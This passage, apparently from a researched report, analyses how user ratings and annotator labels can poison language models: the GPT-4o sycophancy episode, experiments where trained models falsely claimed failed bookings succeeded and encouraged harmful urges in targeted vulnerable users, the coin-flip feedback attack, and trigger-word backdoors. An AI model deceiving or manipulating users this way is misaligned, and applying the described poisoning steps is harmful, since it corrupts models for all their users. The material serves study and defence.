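The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same thing that training had rewarded. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. OpenAI's other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage, could have the same bias. A question set that tested whether the model would contradict a mistaken user might have caught the problem, because its score would not have depended on what users liked.

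It is less obvious why an update that did well with test users drew such complaints after release. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may welcome an occasional compliment but find it grating when they have read fifty. The average rating can also rise while a minority of users becomes very unhappy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users.

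By OpenAI's account, user ratings helped change how a flagship model treated everyone, and OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the change. OpenAI has not said how many ratings went into the signal, so we can't tell from this case how many hostile ratings an attack would need. Many honest users like flattery, so their ratings pushed the model in the same direction without any coordination. An attacker would need a great many accounts to do the same across all topics. OpenAI also caught the problem quickly because it was so visible, while a single false claim about a small company would be harder to notice.

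### What OpenAI has changed and disclosed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations. OpenAI also said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not say how it would measure this. A thumbs-up records a reaction to only one answer, and a user may return every day because they are dependent on the model rather than satisfied with it.

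Later models appear to flatter less. OpenAI claims that GPT‑5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has since retired GPT‑4o. Some independent studies cited in the article had similar results, including one by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT‑5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. The article also counts at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT‑4o. The lawsuits are not a measure of the April update's effects, because that update was live for only a few days, whereas people used other versions of GPT‑4o for long conversations over many months. The reported associations also do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

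Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based on reporting by the American outlet 404 Media, describes hired raters whose judgements OpenAI uses in addition to thumbs ratings. They read users' requests and score ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and their instructions include criteria against excessive flattery. The raters therefore provide a check on users' tastes, although the article does not say how OpenAI weighs their scores against users' ratings.

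OpenAI has also described a way to learn from unhappy users without rewarding a model for pleasing them. According to a post on its alignment research blog, it uses reasoning models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. It uses only conversations from people whose settings permit this, and it does not use mood as a training target, which removes the direct reward for flattery. Some indirect pressure to flatter could remain if developers mostly corrected behaviour that annoyed people, since the search would not find a user who was happy with bad advice.

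A later episode shows that a narrow reward can have wide effects even when users' ratings aren't involved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company unintentionally gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. References to goblins then spread. Staff first noticed the pattern clearly after the launch of GPT‑5.1, when complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar led them to examine its verbal habits.

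OpenAI still has commercial reasons to please users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once in the April update, so the update cannot show what training on user approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested this in a laboratory experiment the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training, on ratings from simulated users.

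They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics. Llama answered, and a second language model played the user and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In most settings this second model was also Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct. Instead of taking a single rating, Williams and colleagues read off the probability p(k) that the model assigned to each possible rating k, and calculated the average:

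reward = Σ k · p(k), for k from 1 to 10

For example, if the simulated user was 60% likely to give an 8 and 40% likely to give a 6, the reward was 7.2. When there were several exchanges, the reward was the average across them.

They then converted these scores into something like thumbs ratings. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the rest as unrated. Out of 160 conversations, this gives ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. They trained the model on these examples for one pass with KTO, the method for learning from single good-or-bad labels, and the updated model then held new conversations. They repeated this cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

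The experiment used four settings. What pleases the user in the short run conflicts with their interests in the first three rows of the table, and with honest disagreement in the last.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels a harmful urge, such as to drink, gamble or steal | Support for the urge | Encourage it and omit the consequences |
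| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Having a good experience after trying it | Play down the risks so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion in a question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

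Before training, Llama behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree fairly often with users on politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asks for permission to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a temporary loan, and suggests how to hide it.

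The booking results involve deception as well as flattery. The user could not see that the call to the booking tool had failed, so a false report of success earned a good rating before the user could discover the failure. At other times the model acted as if the call had never happened and asked for more details, or raised doubts about the trip itself, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

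Williams and colleagues were surprised that KTO could move a model so far from its original behaviour. The method has no special way to find new behaviour; it only reinforces answers the model already produces. But some answers are slightly more accommodating than others, and if these get the thumbs-ups, the next round starts from a more accommodating model. If a product retrains often, attackers who can only rate its answers may therefore be able to get the model to write a sentence it never produced at first.

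Williams and colleagues found the same kind of change in three sizes of Google's open Gemma‑2 model, up to 27 billion parameters. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained the model to imitate only the highest-rated answers, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

### When only 2% of users can be exploited

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for booking, where users cannot see the failed tool call, but much less plausible for therapy talk, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged their urges, and the others did not. The model also received a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent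 on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tested shares of gameable users as small as 2%. Even at 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share fell, so it might also occur below 2%. They did not vary the share in the other settings, so this finding applies only to therapy talk.

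It may seem odd that the other 98% did not outvote this group. Suppose a harmful answer raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l, and let q be the share of gameable users. If the model treats everyone alike, harmful answers change the average rating by

q · g − (1 − q) · l

With q = 0.02, the average rises only if g is more than 49 times l. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can gain g from one without losing l from the other, so the average rises by q · g, which is positive for any q above zero. Honest ratings from the majority therefore protect the majority but do little to protect a minority the model can recognise.

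The model could learn to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups' profiles. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles. They suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. When the opening situations were identical, the model had to distinguish users by their replies and made more mistakes, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

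Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, although here nobody planted the trigger. They also warn that a user could deliberately train a model to behave this way only towards people with a particular profile. They did not test this, but it follows the same logic, and a test on average users would be unlikely to reveal it.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the behaviour, showing no change after training even when all users were gameable. In therapy talk with 2% gameable users, they showed no difference from the original model. The HH update was easier to detect in one respect, because it flattered users generally. A model that was frank with 98% of its users could pass a new sycophancy test and draw few complaints, especially since the other 2% liked its answers.

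### Why safeguards could make the behaviour subtler

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. First they mixed data from two public safety datasets into every round of KTO. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It also improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer but remained about as harmful in therapy conversations. One likely reason is that the safety data did not cover the situations where users rewarded harm, but the researchers did not isolate the cause.

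The second safeguard was a filter in which GPT‑4o‑mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation before training and vetoed those where the assistant behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried three versions, which used a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they kept the vetoed conversations and used them as examples of bad answers. These methods often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was consistently best, and combining their strengths did not help.

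In booking help, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A false confirmation is easy to recognise, but a remark about bad weather looks like ordinary advice. Once the filter removed the obvious way of avoiding a bad rating, the less obvious one received all the reinforcement. A better judge might have caught this too, but any judge will miss some behaviour, and training on user approval will tend to reward whatever it misses.

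That explanation does not apply to therapy talk and political questions, where the filter recognised and removed most of the harmful answers but the model still became harmful. Only borderline answers that the judge had considered acceptable remained in the training data. Learning from these was enough to make the model produce worse ones, because filtering out individual examples does not remove the general tendency that the remaining ones share.

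Asking the model to reason before it answered did not help either. Williams and colleagues gave one of the trained therapy models a private scratchpad, which it had not had in training. The reasoning almost never led to better advice, and the model usually used its notes to justify the harmful answer as good for the user. They caution that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer.

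### How closely the simulated users resemble real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the experiment are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try a harmful activity don't reliably have a good experience and then give the chatbot a higher rating because of it. They aimed to show that this behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is.

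The simulated ratings were also much cleaner than real ones. Only the conversations with the highest or lowest scores on a fine scale received labels, whereas real users click for many reasons, as the disagreements between BlenderBot 3's users and the crowdworkers suggest. Real ratings are also sparser, covering under 5% of BlenderBot 3's messages compared with one eighth of the simulated conversations. Most importantly, the main experiments had no other reward signals competing with the ratings, whereas OpenAI's training does. Those signals might suppress the behaviour, but they failed to in April 2025.

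The experiment may understate the risk in other ways. KTO is a fairly weak way to find high-scoring behaviour, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm, but better methods might exploit the longer conversations. People who approve of bad answers may also rate more often than others. If 2% of users each gave ten times as many ratings as each other user, they would supply 17% of all ratings.

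Williams and colleagues did not test real users, because repeatedly deploying such a model would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people evaluating them on factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues expect real users to be easier to exploit, because a model usually knows nothing about outside evaluators like those in that study. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. This pattern suggests that the training contributed, but it could also arise because those platforms offer companionship and attract lonely people.

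The GPT‑4o update provides some of the missing evidence from real users. It supports the experiment's least surprising assumption, that many people approve of agreeable answers and that a model trained on their approval becomes more agreeable. It provides no evidence that ChatGPT learned to single out vulnerable users. ChatGPT's memory could in principle supply the kind of user profile that made this possible in the experiment. OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened the flattery, which is compatible with that explanation but also with simpler ones.

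Williams and colleagues list several reasons a user might reward harmful answers, including a wish for validation, ignorance of what the chatbot has done, and deliberate poisoning. Training uses the rating whatever the motive, so an attacker who rated like a gameable user would have the same effect. However, 2% of the users on a service with 500 million weekly users is ten million people.

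## One user, a coin-flip prompt and a thumbs-up: the "LLM Hypnosis" experiments

The experiments by Williams and colleagues relied on a whole class of users who rewarded bad answers. Hilel and colleagues instead tested what one user could do with only a chat window and the rating buttons, and found that a few hundred ratings can make a small model prefer a false statement to a true one. The evidence that the model will then include the false statement in its own answers is much weaker.

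*LLM Hypnosis* came out in 2025 and was revised in 2026. The revision has a new subtitle and adds a test of whether the model repeats the false claims in its own words, a second training method, and a check of part of the attack on GPT‑5. Bhagwat, a co-author, lists it as a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Several figures differ between the two versions and the poster, and one of the differences affects how practical the attack looks.

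### Getting the model to write the false sentence

Developers had some reason to think user ratings were fairly safe to train on. Many honest ratings should outweigh a few hostile ones. Much research also suggested that preference tuning changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. And users can only rate what the model has written, so their ratings seem unable to teach it anything it would not already say.

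The attack gets around the last of these. Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to tell everyone that a wag is an animal from the jungles of Africa. No such animal exists, although there is a dog-walking app called Wag. If the attacker asks what a wag is, the model may describe the app or guess at something else, but it will almost never describe the animal. So the attacker supplies two sentences, one about the animal and one about the app, and tells the model to flip a coin and reply with only the sentence that comes up. The attacker clicks thumbs-up if the model replies with the animal sentence and thumbs-down if it replies with the app sentence, then repeats the process.

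The model wrote the reply and a real user rated it, so nothing in the resulting record is forged. This is why Hilel and colleagues call such feedback "malicious but protocol-compliant".

Hilel and colleagues also tried a second form of the prompt, "Flip + Q", which adds the question "What is Wag?" at the end to help the preference carry over from this game to ordinary conversations. The model is then rewarded for the false sentence in a context that contains the same question other users will ask.

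### Why an even chance works best

A short calculation shows why the attacker wants the model to vary its answer. Suppose the model chooses between two sentences and gives the false one with probability p. It computes a number s, the logit, and sets p = σ(s), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Training changes p by changing s.

A thumbs-up on the false sentence makes the training step raise log p. The slope of log p with respect to s is 1 − p, so, leaving aside constants such as the learning rate, each reward pushes the logit up by 1 − p. But the attacker can give this reward only when the false sentence appears, which happens with probability p. The expected push for each prompt sent is therefore

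p × (1 − p)

| Probability of the false sentence | How often the attacker can reward it | Push from each reward | Expected push per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 time in 100 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 1 time in 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 99 times in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The expected push is largest at one half, where it is about 25 times what it is at either extreme.

If the attacker also downvotes the true sentence, the expected effect doubles and still peaks at the same value of p. A thumbs-down on the true sentence raises s by p, and the attacker can give one with probability 1 − p, so downvotes add another p(1 − p) to the expected increase in s.

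"Best" here means best per prompt. If a provider limited how many ratings a person could give but not how many prompts they could send, a patient attacker might prefer a lower p. Each thumbs-up at p = 0.01 pushes nearly twice as hard as one at p = 0.5, though the attacker would need about a hundred prompts for each one.

The model doesn't have to split its answers evenly either, because the curve is flat near its top. Hilel and colleagues found that, when told to flip a coin, Zephyr-7B (a small open model) gave the false sentence 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT‑5 43%. By the formula, Zephyr's rate still gives 87% of the largest possible push, and GPT‑5's gives 98%.

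All of this concerns the model's choice inside the game. The formula doesn't cover how much of the push carries over to the plain question, which only an experiment can measure.

### Training a small model on the ratings

Hilel and colleagues ran the experiment on Zephyr-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Each training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) came from the attacker. The other 1,800 represented honest users and came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on that collection, so these examples should have changed it very little. Using UltraFeedback isolates the effect of the attacker's examples, but it also means that no simulated user asked about wags and rewarded the right answer.

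The "LLM Hypnosis" experiments used KTO for training, with a single pass through the data. Each update used 33 examples, about three of them rated by the attacker, for a total of about 61 updates. A run took less than an hour on a single high-end chip.

"LLM Hypnosis" measured the result with questions that had two possible answers, one false and one sound, and checked which answer the model assigned the higher probability. It also tested the model on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a widely used exam-style benchmark, to see whether its general ability had declined.

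| Training | False answer preferred | TinyMMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 63% |
| Coin flip | 51% | about 60% |
| Coin flip with the question added | 65% | about 60% |
| Whole examples inserted by the attacker | 97% | 63% |

An attacker who could also write the responses taught the model the invented facts almost perfectly. An ordinary user with the better prompt was about two thirds as successful. The model's general ability barely changed in any condition.

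Random guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so the 51% reflects a loss of confidence in the correct answer more than a belief in wags. The change is still large, because Zephyr began by rejecting the false answer 19 times out of 20. At 65%, the model does lean towards the false answer.

There is a further reason to read these scores cautiously. The configuration files in the appendix use one file of invented facts for both training and evaluation. Some of the false options in the test may therefore have been sentences that the model had been rewarded for writing, word for word. Preferring a familiar sentence to an unfamiliar one takes less than learning a fact. (The appendix also describes software that matches prompts with stored sentences according to the label, although the method as stated has the model generate every response. If the software built the poisoned examples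 this way, they are still replies the model could plausibly have given, since the coin-flip prompt permits only two.)

### Choosing a false statement and volunteering it

People usually ask a chatbot a direct question, such as what a wag is, rather than giving it two sentences and asking which is more likely. When Hilel and colleagues tested the model with direct questions, the invented facts mostly did not appear in its answers. The highest rate in the revised version was 16%, after training on 10,000 examples, of which 5,000 were poisoned. Their poster gives 11% for the wag and 8% for false news, both "at large training data volume". All these rates are far below 65%, and no single user of a popular chatbot could supply half the training data.

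Some invented numbers can illustrate the gap. Suppose that before training, when someone asks what a wag is, the model would produce the exact sentence about the animal one time in a million and the one about the app one time in ten thousand. Both are rare because there are so many ways to phrase an answer. Now suppose training makes the animal sentence a thousand times more likely. At one in a thousand, it is now ten times as likely as the app sentence, so the model picks it every time on a two-option test. But a user who asks the open question will still see it only once in a thousand conversations.

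A multiple-choice test compares only two sentences, whereas an open question allows any answer the model might give. Multiple-choice results can therefore change a great deal while answers to open questions hardly change.

The multiple-choice result is still meaningful. Some products use a model to choose between given options, for instance to grade answers or sort documents, and a model with a planted preference could choose wrongly. A leading question ("Is a wag an animal?") is also closer to the multiple-choice test than to the open one. And if a planted sentence appears in even a few percent of open answers, the attacker can upvote those answers directly in the next round of training, without the coin-flip prompt.

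### False headlines and the question of dilution

An invented animal is an easy target because little in the model's earlier training contradicts it, so Hilel and colleagues also tried four false but plausible headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and American unemployment. In the revised version of the paper, the trained model preferred the false headline 80.7% of the time, up from 34% before training. The figure on the poster is 86.7%.

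Zephyr already chose the false headline in a third of cases before the attack, which makes the effect somewhat less impressive. Hilel and colleagues attribute this high baseline to a small model's tendency to make things up. A stronger model would presumably start lower, but it is unclear whether it would also end lower.

Hilel and colleagues also used the headlines to test whether honest ratings dilute the attack. In the 2025 version, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, the model preferred the false headline in 75% to 87% of cases. Adding ordinary data weakened the attack but did not stop it. Adding 1,000 poisoned examples raised the rate from 27% to 85% when there were 2,000 ordinary examples, and from 32% to 73% when there were 10,000.

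The versions disagree on how many poisoned examples produced the 73% figure. The 2025 text gives 1,000 among 10,000 ordinary ones, or about 9% of the total. The revised version gives 100, which would be 1%. This matters for judging the danger to a real product, because it is a tenfold difference in the number of ratings an attacker must give. The 2025 text describes the sweep that produced the 73%, so the count of 100 is best treated as unconfirmed.

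The number of poisoned ratings seems to matter more than their share, partly because of how training works. If a developer adds ordinary examples and still goes through the data once, each update contains fewer poisoned ratings, but there are more updates, so the total effect of the poisoned ratings stays roughly the same. Ordinary examples can cancel that effect only if they push the model in the opposite direction, and ratings of recipes and essays have no particular connection to the Federal Reserve. Hilel and colleagues also claim on their poster that ordinary data helps the poisoned behaviour generalise, but this fits poorly with the drop from 85% to 73% in their earlier figures.

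Honest ratings from real users might protect a model better than the simulated ones. Many people ask chatbots about interest rates, and some of them would give a thumbs-down to a response announcing a rate rise that never happened. Honest ratings would offer little protection on topics few people ask about, such as an obscure animal or a small company.

### Insecure code

The strongest open-ended result came from programming. Programs that exchange data over the internet normally check a certificate to confirm they are connected to the right server. A programmer can switch this check off with one short setting, but then someone who intercepts the connection can read or alter the data. Hilel and colleagues used the same random choice and buttons to reward code with the check switched off.

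In the 2025 version, the share of tests in which the model preferred the insecure code rose from 0–3% to 53%. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 (40%) were poisoned with hostile ratings, although Hilel and colleagues write in the same passage that a few hundred are enough. The revised version adds a test in which the model writes code freely, and 60% of its solutions contained the flaw.

Code probably carried over so much better than facts because the attack required a smaller change to the model's answer. The model can begin an insecure program as usual and then add one setting where the syntax allows it, but to tell a user about wags, it has to give a completely different answer from the first few words. The training prompts also contained a realistic request for code, so the rewarded replies closely resembled those that users would later receive. Heavier poisoning can't fully explain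 the difference, because the invented facts reached only 16% even when half the data was poisoned.

This makes the code result more worrying than the knowledge result, although the paper emphasizes the latter. The code result is also the narrowest, because Hilel and colleagues tested one flaw in one programming library with one model. Automatic scanners that many software companies already run on their code can easily catch such a flaw.

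### KTO and DPO

The 2025 version used only KTO. Hilel and colleagues argued that the attack did not depend on any special property of KTO, but they listed the reliance on a single method as a limitation. In the revised version they added DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. According to the new abstract, the effects "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization", so the vulnerability is not specific to one loss.

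Hilel and colleagues report effects of 11% and 5% with DPO, far smaller than those with KTO, yet they describe the two methods as comparable. A fairer description would be that the attack was substantial on KTO and weak on DPO.

The logit calculation does not explain the difference. For DPO, the attacker needs a pair of replies to the same prompt, one with the animal and one with the app. Preferring the animal pushes s up by (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the value of p. Two samples give such a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is again highest at p = 1/2, and the push is no weaker than under KTO. The difference may come from the training settings, how the pairs were built, or how the two losses carry a preference over from one prompt to another. Until the cause is known, it is hard to predict how well the attack would work under a third method. It has not been tested on reinforcement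 learning with a separate reward model, which is closer to what OpenAI describes for ChatGPT.

### Can ratings change what a model knows?

Hilel and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that preference tuning is shallow. They say it can make "durable knowledge-level updates" as well as adjust tone. The shallow view does have some support, though.

In the formula for the optimal solution given earlier, tuning multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). A response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero however much people like it, so ratings can only bring out what the model could already say. Politeness and caution are easy to bring out because a model trained on large amounts of human text often produces polite and cautious sentences.

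But a language model gives almost no sentence a probability of exactly zero. With the β = 0.1 that Hilel and colleagues used, a reward one point higher than the alternatives' multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A sentence that the model would have produced once in a million answers would then appear in about 2% of them. A single pass through a training set falls well short of this ideal solution. Still, the formula shows that there is no sharp line between style and knowledge, because in training a new fact is text that used to be very improbable.

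Whether this result counts as knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Someone who knows that the wag is a jungle animal will mention it when asked, recognise the fact when it is reworded, and infer that a wag would do badly in a desert. The multiple-choice scores show a change in which statements the model ranks higher, for four headlines and two invented entities (the wag and Drizzle). The open-ended answers suggest that the model seldom mentions the new claim on its own. To count as durable, the change would also have to survive further training on other users' ratings of other answers.

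So ratings can alter a model's judgements about facts, contrary to the shallow view. The experiments are much weaker evidence that one user can reliably make a model state a new fact to everyone.

### From Zephyr to a commercial chatbot

The revised version of the paper tests GPT‑5, but only on the first half of the attack. Hilel and colleagues showed that GPT‑5 follows the coin-flip prompt and gives the false sentence 43% of the time. They did not train it on the ratings, which nobody outside OpenAI could do. The test therefore shows that an ordinary user can get a current commercial model to give the false sentence some of the time, as the attack requires, but not how OpenAI's training would use the ratings.

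At a rate of 43%, collecting 200 thumbs-ups takes about 465 prompts, or fewer if the thumbs-downs count too. One person could send them in a few days. That person couldn't know how many of the ratings would survive filtering, how much other data they would be mixed with, or how heavily the provider weighs user approval against its other reward signals. The largest training set in the sweep had 11,000 examples. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned ratings and hardly on their share, it might persist in a set of several million, but that is far beyond the sizes tested, and the trend was already weakening at 10,000.

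The published version of the attack also looks nothing like normal use, because one account sends several hundred requests that each tell the model to toss a coin between the same two kinds of statement. A provider that searched for repetition would find them quickly. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that stop the attack. They say they contacted the major providers before publishing to help them prepare defences. As of October 2026, it appears that no provider has responded publicly and no independent group has repeated the experiment.

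*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to products built on language models, lists feedback poisoning among the risks for cloud applications. In this attack, an adversary manipulates the rating feature that a company uses to retrain its model. The review classifies it under data poisoning in the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks that many software companies use. Anyone who audits such a product therefore has reason to check its rating buttons, though the entry describes a possible attack and cites no known case.

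## Annotators who plant a hidden trigger: backdoors through preference labels

In the coin-flip attack, a user has to get a chatbot to produce a false sentence before rewarding it. An attack is easier for annotators who are paid to help teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. They write such requests, compare two candidate answers and mark the less harmful one. A dishonest annotator already has harmful answers on the screen and only needs to choose the more harmful one.

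The main experiments on this kind of attack date from 2023 and 2024 and used open models that companies have since replaced several times. Most of what researchers know about how poisoned labels pass through the stages of training still comes from these experiments.

### A secret word in the prompt

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who ends each harmful request with a secret word and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator hopes that the trained model will behave safely when the word is absent but comply with any request that contains it. The annotator would then not need to search for wording that gets past the safety training.

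Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which annotators had compared answers for harmlessness in about 42,500 conversations. In a chosen share of the conversations, they added the word and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in the usual order, first training the reward model and then applying reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm.

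The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often the model gave the higher score to the answer that the original annotator had judged less harmful.

| Poisoned share of labels | 7B model, no secret word | 7B model, secret word added | 13B model, secret word added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% | 45% |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | 42% |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | 30% |
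| 5% | 74% | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | 28% |

If the secret word reversed every judgement of a reward model that agrees with annotators 74% of the time, agreement would fall to 26%. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, the reversal was therefore nearly complete. Poisoning 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to push agreement below the 50% expected from guessing when the word was present. Accuracy without the word did not fall, so a developer who tested the reward model in the normal way would see nothing wrong.

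Honest labels did little to weaken the attack because they did not contradict the poisoned ones. The trigger word appeared only in the attacker's prompts, so the reward model could fit both sets of labels by reversing its judgement whenever the word was present. The choice of trigger hardly mattered, as all six alternatives that Rando and Tramèr tried worked, including a single symbol and a row of question marks.

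### Why reinforcement learning resists small doses

The finished language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had it answer 224 test prompts with and without the secret word, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, ten times the share that corrupted the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. The 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at about the same share, and both continued to answer ordinary prompts safely.

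One reason is that the attacker no longer controls the labels at this stage, because the reward model scores the answers. The attacker's influence now depends on the developer reusing the prompts that contain the secret word for reinforcement learning, and on the model answering at least some of them harmfully. If the model gives harmful answers to 5% of these prompts, one pass through the data produces about 11 harmful answers to reward when there are 212 poisoned prompts, and about 106 when there are 2,127, which is 5% of the dataset.

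The attack also depends on how much higher the reward model scores harmful answers, which the accuracy figures above don't measure. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, a reward lead of m multiplies an answer's odds by exp(m/β). If β = 0.1 and a harmful answer starts with a probability of 5%, a lead of 0.1 would raise that probability to only 13%, whereas a lead of 0.5 would raise it to 89%. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's preference for harmful answers grew stronger as the poisoning ratio rose. A reward model trained on 0.5% poisoned data can therefore fail the accuracy test but still favor harmful answers too weakly to change the language model.

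Another of their tests suggests that this pull matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. At a ratio of 3%, one pass of PPO did not plant the backdoor, but two passes did. The resulting backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the model had seen more poisoned prompts. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the ratio matters more than the absolute count. Experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggested the opposite, but they used KTO, which has no separate reward model whose confidence depends on the ratio.

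Rando and Tramèr offer a different explanation for the resistance. Annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so this kind of training has to tolerate wrong labels, and that tolerance may also protect it from malicious ones. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own results, because the reward model learns directly from the noisy labels and was the first part to fail.

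An attacker can also use less poisoned data by targeting a single topic. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% of the data was enough, but the backdoor had limited effect on other topics. Reinforcement learning resisted small amounts of poisoned data, but with enough of it, models trained with PPO learned to obey the secret word even on unfamiliar topics. Models trained only to imitate the poisoned answers did not learn to do this.

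The 5% figure assumes that the developer does not check labels for sabotage and uses the same prompts in both stages. If the prompts for reinforcement learning came from elsewhere, the secret word would never appear during that stage. Rando and Tramèr also altered old data rather than collecting new comparisons, so their attacker could not adapt to the model in training. They think 5%, which would take more than 2,000 false labels in a dataset of this size, may be impractical for a real attacker.

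### Four attackers with other powers

Researchers soon tested attackers who controlled different parts of the data. In *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can no longer alter prompts, only reverse existing labels, and wants to make answers longer. Companies often charge by the token, so longer answers cost more.

Their method, RankPoison, selects which labels to reverse. It starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, keeps those where a clean reward model gives both answers similar safety scores, then reverses the ones with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and it gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts. When they instead reversed labels on random pairs in which the shorter answer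 was preferred, that figure was only 57%, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison.

Wang and colleagues also built a version with an inconspicuous trigger, questions beginning with "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of those questions and 54% of other prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that reversing labels is more realistic than adding strange words, since annotators usually just rank answers. But RankPoison searches the entire dataset for the best pairs to reverse, and an annotator sees only their own assignments, so the attack better fits someone who can edit the finished dataset.

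In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker insert complete comparisons. The attacker aimed to make a model mention a company, product or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. The attack used no trigger, so it would affect every user. A language model rewrote good answers to include the mention, and the attacker marked the rewritten answers as preferred. The attacker also inserted pairs that trained the reward model to penalise mentions with the wrong sentiment.

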